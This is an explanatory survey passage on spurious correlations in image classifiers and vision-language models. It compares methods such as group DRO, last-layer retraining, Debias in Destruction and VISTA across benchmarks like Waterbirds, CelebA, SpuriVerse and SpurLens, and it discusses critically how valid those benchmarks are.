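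| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| One epoch | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Under standard settings, ERM and group DRO both classified at least 99.9 percent of the training images correctly in every group. With the strong penalty, neither fit all the training images, and they misclassified different ones. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group training accuracy fell to 35.7 percent, while group DRO's was 97.5 percent.

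Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_g to each group's loss before comparing the groups, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. At C = 2, the best value on the tuning set, this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6 to 90.5 percent, and average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

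After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7 percent for ERM, 88.0 for upweighting and 91.4 for group DRO. On CelebA the figures were 47.8, 83.3 and 88.9. Upweighting achieved most of group DRO's gain over ERM on these two photograph datasets. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, upweighting did slightly worse than ERM, while group DRO did 11 points better.

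Group DRO also worked fairly well with imprecise bias labels. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label on CelebA with one for lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the original four groups was 78.9 percent, down from 86.7 percent with the gender label. The 64 groups averaged about 2,500 images each, whereas most groups in Biased MNIST are empty when all cues are labelled.

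### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) leaves the representation as ERM made it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a network by ERM on the full, biased training set.
2. Discard its last layer and compute the representations of a small set of images in which all groups have the same size. This is usually a subset of the tuning set, cut down to the size of its smallest group.
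3. Train a new last layer on these representations by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero.
4. Repeat step 3 on ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune. The table compares DFR's worst-group accuracy with that of other methods. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives more weight to images that a first network misclassified, much as LfF does.

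| Method | Bias labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| JTT | For tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | For tuning | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Group DRO | For training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| DFR | For tuning and the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% |

DFR matches group DRO without bias labels for the main training set, but it trains on labelled images that JTT and Correct-N-Contrast use only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has such images should train on them too.

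### Whether the cue has to leave the representation

DFR can only work if ERM's representation already contains the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing networks on images of birds against plain grey. A network trained with the usual 95 percent bias had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 percent on birds with land or water backgrounds and 93.7 percent on birds against grey. With a 100 percent bias, the figures were 38.4 and 94 percent. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5 percent, so the biased networks had learned to recognise the birds almost as well.

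All of these networks were first trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so they may have learned the core feature there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran another test without this pretraining. Each image had a 0 or a 1 from MNIST in its top half, as the cue, and a harder object in its bottom half. When the cue always matched the label in training, the networks scored 0 percent in the worst group. A new linear classifier on the same representations could still identify the bottom half with high accuracy when the objects were other digits or clothes, but not when they were cars and trucks. When the cue didn't match the label in 1 percent of training images, the new classifier came close to the best possible accuracy for all three kinds of object. Kirichenko and colleagues report a similar result for Colored MNIST, including for networks that had scored 0 percent in the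 worst group.

If networks trained with ERM still learn the core feature, group DRO may succeed because it trains a better last layer. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of networks trained with ERM and with group DRO. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8 to 91.1 percent, while group DRO's went from 90.6 to 90.0 percent. Across six image and text datasets, no training method they compared beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had retrained last layers. The choice of network and its pretraining mattered more. With ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, ERM followed by DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 97 percent on Waterbirds and 92 percent on CelebA.

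Zhang and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from Colored MNIST. As the colour cue grew stronger, images of the same digit in different colours moved further apart in the representation, and worst-group accuracy fell. They also prove that, within a class,

worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B · C₁ · D + a sampling term,

where D is the largest average distance between the representations of two groups, B limits the size of the last layer's weights and C₁ limits how fast the loss can change. Their method, Correct-N-Contrast, reduces D. It uses an ERM network's predictions as a substitute for bias labels, then trains a second network to bring images together if they share a class but not a prediction, and to separate them if they share a prediction but not a class.

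The two sets of findings are compatible because the inequality guarantees a small gap in loss when the distance is small, but does not imply a large gap when the distance is large. If red and green 3s differ only along a colour direction and the last layer's weights are perpendicular to it, both get the same scores however far apart they are. For accuracy alone, the cue often doesn't need to be removed from the representation, provided that some balanced images are available to train the last layer. The version of Colored MNIST by Kim and colleagues has no clear exceptions in training, so it provides no balanced images for this purpose.

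A new last layer also cannot use features that the earlier layers represent poorly. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network rely less on texture, using pictures from which a style-transfer program had removed the original texture. On test images where shape and texture conflict, retraining the last layer raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4 to 34.0 percent. Training a whole network on the same pictures gave 81.4 percent. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert examined DFR on medical data as well in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). They concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

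### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that benchmarks often disagree on which methods work best, which makes all these results harder to use. They took the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published for many methods and correlated them across datasets. Waterbirds correlated only mildly with CelebA and negatively with NICO++, a collection of 60 kinds of object in six contexts. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++.

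The number of groups may explain part of this. NICO++ has 360 groups, at least one of which is empty in training, and its tuning set has only about 24 images per group, so DFR has little balanced data to use. Yang and colleagues do not count NICO++ as a spurious-correlation dataset.

Bell and colleagues propose three tests for a benchmark:

- **ERM failure:** ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
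- **Discriminative power:** different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

The last test needs a measure of similarity. Mutual information between cue and label will not do, because it ignores whether a network can use the cue. A network that receives only greyscale images cannot exploit the colours in Colored MNIST, however closely they follow the label. Bell and colleagues instead compare two trained networks:

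K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ].

X and Y are the images and labels of the worst test group, M_ERM is a network trained by ERM, and M_RW is the same kind of network trained with group upweighting. K is high if upweighting makes the correct labels much more probable, so a high K suggests that the cue was a large part of the difficulty. The published values are small enough to be averages per image. If they are, and if the logarithm is natural, Colored MNIST's K of 0.80 means the upweighted network typically gives the correct label about 2.2 times the probability that the ERM network gives it. On CelebA the factor would be about 11.

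K changed as intended when Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds. It rose as they strengthened the link between bird and background or added noise to the birds, and it fell as they added noise to the backgrounds. They also made Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, which had the same K.

They then measured how quickly two benchmarks' agreement on methods falls as their K values move apart. A convergent validity of 0.24 means the correlation drops by 0.24 for each unit of difference in K. The table gives their results for ten benchmarks, with the best method's worst-group accuracy in the last column.

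| Benchmark | Convergent validity | K | Spread across methods | Spread across groups, ERM | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.41 | 1.32 | 5.31 | 12.65 | LISA, 86.98% |
| Citybirds | 0.41 | 1.32 | 11.01 | 15.57 | ReWeight, 90.50% |
| CelebA | 0.34 | 2.39 | 13.90 | 23.61 | DFR, 87.78% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.33 | 1.35 | 22.94 | 31.52 | CBLoss, 75.08% |
| CivilComments (text) | 0.30 | 1.00 | 8.06 | 19.40 | Group DRO, 72.53% |
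| Colored MNIST | 0.24 | 0.80 | 22.45 | 35.68 | LISA, 71.09% |
| MetaShift | 0.15 | 0.18 | 2.95 | 9.84 | ReSample, 80.00% |
| ImageNetBG | 0.03 | −0.01 | 2.16 | 0.65 | CRT, 78.22% |
| Animals vs. Plants | −0.01 | 0.22 | 2.96 | 6.47 | Group DRO, 91.75% |
| MultiNLI (text) | −0.04 | −0.15 | 10.89 | 10.81 | Group DRO, 75.58% |

Colored MNIST does very well on the first two tests, with the widest spread across groups and the second widest across methods, after CheXpert. Its convergent validity is moderate, so its ranking of methods predicts rankings on similar benchmarks less reliably than the Waterbirds ranking does. Bell and colleagues reject ImageNetBG on all three tests, and MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants on convergent validity. They attribute MultiNLI's failure to its use for a purpose it wasn't designed for, rather than to the dataset itself.

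These measurements are rough. There is no fixed threshold for passing, and MetaShift passes with a spread across methods of 2.95 while ImageNetBG fails with 2.16. Each convergent validity score is the slope of a line fitted to fewer than ten points. Waterbirds and Citybirds also share birds and group sizes, so their agreement with each other probably helps put both at the top of the table.

LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of images, is the best method on Waterbirds in the table, although DFR was the best in the published scores. The two results come from different experiments. For the table, Bell and colleagues trained the networks themselves, following the procedure of Yang and colleagues and giving every method access to bias labels. LISA also led ReWeight, a form of group upweighting, by only 0.3 points, so a new set of runs could easily produce a different winner.

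### Choosing a method by the most similar benchmark

Someone with a new dataset could choose the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was group DRO. Bell and colleagues suggest averaging only over valid benchmarks, which favours ReSample, a method that draws more often from small groups. They consider it better still to compute K for the new dataset and use the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. They tested these rules by treating each of eight image datasets in turn as the new one. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

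| New dataset | Group DRO | ReSample | Choice from the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | 87.41 (CBLoss, from CheXpert) |
| CheXpert | 71.82 | 74.21 | 73.95 (ReWeight, from Citybirds) |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | 88.52 (LISA, from Waterbirds) |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | 71.09 (LISA, from Waterbirds) |
| MetaShift | 75.90 | 80.00 | 72.31 (LISA, from Colored MNIST) |
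| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | 35.56 (ReSample, from MetaShift) |
| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | 86.68 (ReWeight, from Citybirds) |
| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | 59.25 (Focal, from NICO++) |

Choosing the method that won on the closest benchmark was the best choice on five of the eight datasets, counting the tie on NICO++. Most of the gains are small. On average, this rule beats group DRO by about 0.3 points but does about 0.5 points worse than always using ReSample. The main reason for that shortfall is MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. Its closest valid benchmark was Colored MNIST, and the method that won there did almost eight points worse than ReSample on MetaShift.

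The most realistic trial used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, which Bell and colleagues sorted into 42 classes and grouped by geographic region. Choosing a method by the closest benchmark raised accuracy in the worst region by 0.6 points over group DRO. K was low, which suggests that spurious cues are not the main reason for the poor results in some regions. Bell and colleagues question whether methods designed to remove such cues help much there.

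They also state several limits. Every test requires well-defined groups, and K requires accurate bias labels. K depends on the network, so it cannot compare image benchmarks that use ResNet-50 with text benchmarks that use a language model. One outlier can make a standard deviation large, and a benchmark may have a property that their test misses. They argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because its binary gender labels, assigned by outside annotators, reinforce a view of gender that could harm non-binary people.

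### Copied scores and new experiments

Researchers still use these datasets. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called D2CP on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and Colored MNIST. D2CP uses a diffusion model, an image generator, to split each image into separate concepts. It treats the concepts that most influence a biased classifier as the cue and derives bias labels from them. It then trains one branch of a network on the class and another on the cue, and removes from each branch the directions that the other's classifier uses. The training objective is still group DRO.

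Zhao and colleagues copied earlier methods' scores from the original papers wherever they could. The competing scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are all copied, those on Colored MNIST all come from new runs, and those on MetaShift are a mixture. The table compares worst-group accuracies in percent. XRM is an earlier method that infers group labels, which D2CP also uses.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Colored MNIST |
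|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, new run | 75.0 | 67.4 | 71.7 | 9.4 |
| XRM's labels alone, new run | 86.3 | 84.6 | 74.9 | 91.0 |
| D2CP | 90.8 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 92.0 |
| Best competitor without bias labels in training | 89.9 | 91.1 | 77.5 | 90.5 |

D2CP leads the best competitors on Waterbirds and CelebA by less than one point, and these comparisons mix different networks. D2CP uses a vision transformer, whereas the copied scores for JTT and Correct-N-Contrast match those that Kirichenko and colleagues listed in 2022 beside their ResNet-50 results. On CelebA, plain ERM reaches 67.4 percent with the transformer, about 20 points more than Kirichenko and colleagues reported with ResNet-50. The new runs are better evidence because they share one network. In these runs, D2CP adds about five to seven points to XRM's labels on the photographs but only one point on Colored MNIST.

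Published scores also vary when the network stays the same. With ResNet-50, ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 60.0 to 74.9 percent across the experiments described here, excluding the much lower scores under a strong weight penalty or after a single epoch. Group DRO scored 91.4 percent in its original paper and 84.79 percent in the runs by Bell and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues list it at 86.5 percent. Given these differences, a one-point lead over a score copied from another paper is weak evidence that a method is better.

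Even datasets called Colored MNIST differ. Bell and colleagues do not describe their version, but their best score of 71.09 percent is consistent with the two-class dataset of Arjovsky and colleagues, where wrong labels limit a shape classifier to 75 percent. Zhao and colleagues also use two classes and cite the same source, but they report worst-group accuracy above 90 percent for several methods, which would be impossible if a quarter of the test labels were wrong at random.

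Zhao and colleagues describe D2CP as working without group labels, but they choose the final network by its worst-group accuracy on the tuning set, which requires group labels. DomainBed showed how much the rule for choosing a network can affect results. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 networks to compare 20 methods under one procedure. They found that choosing the network with the best accuracy on its worst class, which requires only class labels, was surprisingly effective.

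Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) change both the method and the test data in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. They point out that group DRO assumes the training images in each group are typical of that group, which is doubtful when a group has only 56 images. Their extension protects against changes within groups as well as changes in group sizes. It allows each group's representations to shift by up to ε/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and ε is a constant to tune, so the smallest groups get the most protection. They report that existing methods fail when the rare group differs between training and test, even if the only change is that the same images are split differently.

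## Ordinary image collections where nobody planted the cue

In most of the datasets so far, someone knew the cue in advance, and nearly every image had a cue value that pointed to one label. In an ordinary photo collection, the cue may be unknown, appear in only a few images or be only weakly correlated with the label. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the usual benchmarks differ from such collections, then tested whether methods that need no bias labels still help under more realistic conditions.

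### How strong a cue is and how many images it affects

Kuang and colleagues score each value of a cue separately, such as red and green, because one value may be misleading and another harmless. The bias magnitude of a cue value a is

ρ(a) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / P(y | a)],

where the sum runs over the labels, P(y) is the share of label y in the whole training set and P(y | a) is its share among images with that cue value. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero if the cue value tells us nothing about the label.

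Bias prevalence is the share of images whose cue value exceeds a chosen threshold in magnitude. The remaining images are bias-neutral, a category missing from the usual division into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images.

In COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, skateboards are correlated with men. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the people in a collection are men, 8 percent of the pictures include a skateboard, and 90 percent of those show a man. The magnitude is 0.51 for pictures with a skateboard and about 0.002 for the others, because the absence of a skateboard barely changes the chance that the person is a man. At a threshold of 0.1, only the skateboard pictures count, so the prevalence is 0.08.

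At this threshold, Kuang and colleagues measured a prevalence of 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, and 0.15 for race and predicted risk of reoffending in COMPAS, a table of criminal records. The existing benchmarks had a prevalence of 1. Magnitudes were also much lower in the real datasets than in the benchmarks. On Colored MNIST with ten equally common colours and 98 percent alignment, the formula gives every colour a magnitude of about 3.2.

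Part of the difference follows from arithmetic. If one of a cue's two values appears in a fraction p of the images and raises one label's share by d, the other value can raise the other label's share by only d × p/(1 − p). In the skateboard example, a skateboard raises the share of men by 40 points, but its absence raises the share of women by only 3.5. Both values can be strongly misleading only if the cue is about as common as the label it accompanies, which benchmark designers arrange deliberately.

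The comparison rests on a few datasets with one chosen cue each, and not all of them fit the pattern. In CelebA, the link between heavy make-up and gender looks much like one in a benchmark. A natural cue may also lack distinct values. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images* (2025) had to divide tissue size into "small" and "large" before applying group-based methods.

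### When most images are neutral

Kuang and colleagues recreated these conditions on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. In one version, a single cue value matches its label in 98 percent of cases, and the other values have no preferred label. In another, each of the ten values matches its label half the time. They also included training sets with no cue, because in practice nobody knows beforehand whether a collection is biased.

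They tested LfF and Lee and colleagues' feature-swapping method, which both rely on a deliberately biased network. The table gives unbiased accuracy in percent. DiD is a remedy described below.

| Training set | ERM | LfF | LfF with DiD | Feature swapping | Swapping with DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ten colours at 98% | 53.4 | 64.6 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 70.5 |
| Digits, one colour at 98% | 89.8 | 63.4 | 89.1 | 72.2 | 89.0 |
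| Digits, ten colours at 50% | 91.7 | 69.7 | 91.2 | 74.9 | 91.4 |
| Digits, no cue | 94.1 | 70.2 | 93.2 | 75.2 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ten corruptions at 98% | 35.4 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 39.5 | 42.8 |
| CIFAR-10, one corruption at 98% | 65.1 | 54.2 | 63.1 | 54.5 | 61.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ten corruptions at 50% | 64.3 | 55.4 | 62.8 | 56.1 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-10, no cue | 67.9 | 52.0 | 57.3 | 58.5 | 64.6 |

Both methods beat ERM under the usual benchmark conditions and lose to it everywhere else. With one misleading colour, LfF is 26 points behind ERM. It is less accurate even on bias-conflicting digits, at 58.0 percent compared with 85.2 for ERM.

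The biased network is the cause. With 60,000 digits and equally common colours, the version with one misleading colour has about 5,900 bias-aligned images, 120 bias-conflicting ones and 54,000 neutral ones. Colour helps little with the neutral images, so the biased network learns their shapes and classifies most of them correctly.

LfF then treats these images as if the network had solved them by colour. A neutral 7 that the biased network recognises by shape can get as little weight as a red 3 that it recognises by colour, even though neutral images are the best material for learning shape. The weight would shift to the few exceptions and to any digits that are hard for other reasons, such as untidy handwriting. Kuang and colleagues tracked the weights during training and found that the neutral images did receive low weights.

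Some of the loss may also come from the hyperparameters. Kuang and colleagues used the methods' defaults, but Shrestha and colleagues had found that LfF needs a different *q* for each dataset.

The artificial versions are also less like COCO than they may seem. By the formula above, each colour has a magnitude of 0.37 when all ten match their digits half the time. When one colour matches its digit 98 percent of the time, the other nine still have a magnitude of about 0.29, because they rarely appear on that digit. At the threshold of 0.1, both versions would have a prevalence of 1. At a threshold of 1, the prevalence would be 0 in the first version and 0.1 in the second.

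### Hiding the shape from the biased network

Kuang and colleagues propose a remedy, Debias in Destruction (DiD), that stops the biased network from learning the core feature. DiD cuts each image into patches and shuffles them before passing it to that network. This breaks up the shape of a digit but keeps its colour. The debiased network still trains on intact images, and the weights work as before.

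The biased network can now do well only on images with a helpful colour, so the neutral images keep a high loss and a high weight. On digits, this recovers almost all the accuracy that LfF and feature swapping had lost. With one misleading colour, LfF with DiD reaches 90.5 percent on the bias-conflicting images, about five points above ERM.

ERM still does better overall than these methods when the cue is weak, rare or absent, even if they use DiD. Kuang and colleagues also ran both methods with BiasEnsemble, which filters out likely exceptions before training the biased network. Across the resulting four methods, two datasets and three such conditions, ERM has higher unbiased accuracy in all 24 comparisons, with or without DiD. Its lead is 7 to 26 points without DiD and 0.4 to 11.6 points with it.

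With one misleading colour, the methods also seem to overcorrect. ERM got 99.3 percent of the bias-aligned digits right, but feature swapping with BiasEnsemble got 41.8 percent, and adding DiD lowered this to 32.0 percent.

DiD needs no information about the cue, but its user has to know which feature to destroy and how. Shuffling patches suits digits because shape is their only core feature. For hair colour on CelebA, Kuang and colleagues converted the images to greyscale instead. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with one misleading corruption, they tried nine ways of hiding the object. Patches of 8 × 8 pixels raised LfF's accuracy from 54.2 to 63.1 percent, while the other eight methods reached at most 55.8 percent.

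CelebA is the only test that uses photographs with a cue nobody planted or selected for. On CelebA, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6 to 73.1 percent but lowered average accuracy from 95.8 to 80.5 percent. With DiD, worst-group accuracy was 81.6 percent and average accuracy was 86.9 percent. Group DRO, which uses bias labels, reached 91.5 percent worst-group accuracy and 92.0 percent average accuracy.

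### Finding cues in a model's mistakes

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for natural cues without first choosing a label or a cue. They studied large vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures after training on vast collections of images and text. Nobody could label every possible cue in such a collection, so they worked backwards from mistakes:

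1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks. It got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then judged which mistakes a spurious cue could explain and suggested the cue. This left 1,717 questions, of which human reviewers accepted 194.
3. For each question, they wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. An image generator made ten pictures of each.
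4. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max on both sets of pictures. A question stayed if at least one model was at least 30 points less accurate with the cue.

A model may answer that it is raining when a picture shows a person holding an umbrella, even though the sun is visibly shining. It should do better on sunny pictures without an umbrella.

SpuriVerse is a benchmark of 124 cues, each with the original question and ten generated pictures that contain the cue. In 37 percent of cases, the most prominent object distracts the model from the one the question is about, and in 33 percent, the cue is an object that often appears alongside the wrong answer. Some of the rest are closer to ordinary errors of perception, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person.

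The last check is fairly lenient, since a 30-point difference on ten pictures is only three pictures. If a cue had no effect and a model got half of the pictures right, the cue would pass by chance about 13 percent of the time. With three independent models, it would pass on at least one about 35 percent of the time. 64 percent of the questions passed, so chance cannot explain most of the list, but some of the 124 cues may be false positives.

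Yang, Lee and colleagues tested 15 models on these questions and on a random sample of ordinary ones from the same benchmarks. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of seven of the models.

| Model | Original questions with a cue | Generated pictures with a cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
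| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

All 15 models scored below random guessing on the original questions. GPT-4o was almost certain to, because the benchmark consists of questions it had already got wrong. The other models' scores are more informative, but those models probably share some of GPT-4o's weaknesses, and a question may be hard for reasons besides the cue. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about newer ones.

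Telling GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features and then answer without using them raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16.1 to 41.9 percent, but lowered it by two points on ordinary ones. Asking it only to reason step by step gave 25.0 percent on the original questions.

### Training on some cues and testing on others

Yang, Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on most of the cues and tested them on the rest. Success on the unseen cues would suggest that a model can learn to resist misleading cues in general. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five data splits, with Llama 3.2 11B first and Qwen2.5-VL 7B second.

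| Fine-tuned on | Original questions, unseen cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 / 35.2 | 73.4 / 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 / 34.4 | 71.2 / 79.8 |
| Original questions with cues | 59.2 / 45.6 | 66.5 / 81.4 |
| Generated pictures with cues | 80.0 / 78.4 | 56.8 / 67.2 |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2 / 64.8 | 64.7 / 74.5 |

Training on the generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on unseen cues but reduced accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Yang, Lee and colleagues infer that the models had been using shortcuts to answer some of the ordinary questions.

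The models may also have learned a new shortcut. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* that option B is the correct answer to more than 60 percent of SpuriVerse questions. A model that always chose B would therefore outscore every untuned model on the original questions and match the 59.2 percent that Llama reached after training on them. Always choosing B would also lower accuracy on ordinary questions. This shortcut alone cannot explain scores near 80 percent, but it could explain part of the gain. Yang, Lee and colleagues do not report a test with the options shuffled, and each test set has only about 25 original questions.

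Ye and colleagues shuffled the options in their own experiments. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B on 641 questions from other datasets, chosen to require several steps of reasoning and to be hard to answer by a shortcut. The model's accuracy on SpuriVerse fell from 37.5 to 34.8 percent, so careful selection of training questions was not enough, at least at this scale. *MVI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of misleading pictures, suggests a possible reason, which is that shortcuts are hard to remove when the training data gives correct answers without the reasoning behind them.

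### Natural cues in ImageNet and COCO

SpuriVerse covers only cues that had already caused a mistake. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) searches more systematically for cues that affect whether a vision-language model recognises an object. For each class, GPT-4 suggests up to 32 things that often appear with the object. A detector then ranks real photographs by how clearly they show each one. SpurLens asks the model whether the object is present and compares its answers for photographs at the top of the ranking with those at the bottom.

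Llama 3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96 percent of the time in street scenes and 83 percent of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported nonexistent hydrants seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

The table shows results for 100 ImageNet classes and the COCO classes. Each cell gives the percentage of "yes" answers with the strongest cue present, then the percentage without it.

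| Model | ImageNet, object present | COCO, object present | ImageNet, object absent | COCO, object absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.4 / 91.7 | 95.3 / 80.1 | 12.1 / 0.5 | 13.5 / 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 97.0 / 83.3 | 96.9 / 86.4 | 18.8 / 1.9 | 6.8 / 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 90.6 / 72.9 | 95.0 / 80.0 | 9.0 / 0.5 | 18.1 / 3.8 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 93.0 / 77.3 | 95.6 / 79.6 | 18.4 / 1.0 | 21.8 / 2.7 |
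| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7 / 83.8 | 88.0 / 67.6 | 5.2 / 0.2 | 11.2 / 1.4 |

Every model depended on context in both collections, including Qwen3.5, which came out in February 2026. Without the cue, it did worse than the older Qwen2-VL on ImageNet and better on COCO. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank models, because the search may miss a model's strongest cue.

The gaps are probably larger than a typical cue would produce, since SpurLens keeps only the cue with the largest gap in each class. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that chance does not explain them. But these are real photographs, which may differ in more than the cue. A hydrant in a warehouse, for example, may also be smaller, darker or of an unusual type.

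Instructions helped less here than on SpuriVerse. When Hosseini and colleagues named the strongest cue in the question, Qwen2-VL falsely reported absent objects half as often, but its gap in recognising present objects widened from 6.2 to 8.1 points. A simple classifier that used only the output of a vision encoder, the part of such a model that processes the image, also had a gap of about 6 points, so the language part is not the only source of the problem.

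Both searches depend on questions with known answers. *SPELUNKA* (2026) notes that most methods for finding unknown cues look for images on which a model does badly at a defined classification task. These methods are of little use for a collection with no clear measure of performance.

### Pretraining, varied data and the cost in ordinary accuracy

None of these studies directly compares broader pretraining with a debiasing method, but indirect evidence from the older benchmarks favours pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues found that, on Waterbirds, the choice of pretrained network mattered more than the training method. Hosseini and colleagues consider Waterbirds and CelebA too easy for vision-language models that have not been trained on them. On ImageNet, *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that a vision transformer's training method strongly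 affects how much it relies on features outside the object.

However, a larger collection can introduce new spurious cues. CLIP learned the link between cartons and Chinese watermarks from web data, and the gaps on ImageNet and COCO show that models still rely on many other such cues after broad pretraining.

Changing how a model uses the image can help further. Ye and colleagues' VISTA method splits the work between two models. A language model without access to the image breaks the question into simple ones, such as whether the men are holding tools. A vision-language model answers these one at a time and rejects any that call for interpretation. It isn't given the original question, so it has less opportunity to infer the answer from the setting.

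Ye and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning on the same 641 questions. They compared VISTA with Qwen2.5-VL 7B alone on SpuriVerse and on SeedBench, a benchmark of everyday scenes.

| System | SpuriVerse | SeedBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, direct answer | 37.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, step-by-step reasoning | 47.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned | 34.8% | 75.7% |
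| Qwen2.5-VL, reinforcement learning | 44.5% | 78.0% |
| VISTA, trained | 53.8% | 76.4% |
| VISTA, trained, no refusals | 51.4% | 77.3% |

On SpuriVerse, VISTA scores 16 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL does when answering directly, though step-by-step reasoning alone accounts for ten of those points. On SeedBench, the gain is one point. Compared with the best version of Qwen2.5-VL on each benchmark, VISTA is six points ahead on SpuriVerse and less than two behind on SeedBench. Allowing the vision model to answer every question lowers the SpuriVerse score and raises the SeedBench score, which suggests that some context is useful in everyday scenes. VISTA fell further behind on SeedBench when Ye and colleagues replaced Qwen with Gemma 3 without retraining. It then scored 64.4 percent on SeedBench, five points less than Gemma with step-by-step reasoning, and 43.9 percent on SpuriVerse, five points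 more.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a gain without such a loss. Its method, PURGE, trains LLaVA 1.6 to unlearn links between objects and their surroundings. The original model wrongly reported an object in 56 to 65 percent of pictures that showed its usual surroundings without it, and the PURGE versions did so in about 12 to 23 percent. On AMBER, a separate benchmark, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed objects and false reports, rose from 87.0 to 93.2. But AMBER mainly tests whether models report things that are not there, which is the error PURGE targets, so the higher score does not rule out losses on other kinds of question.
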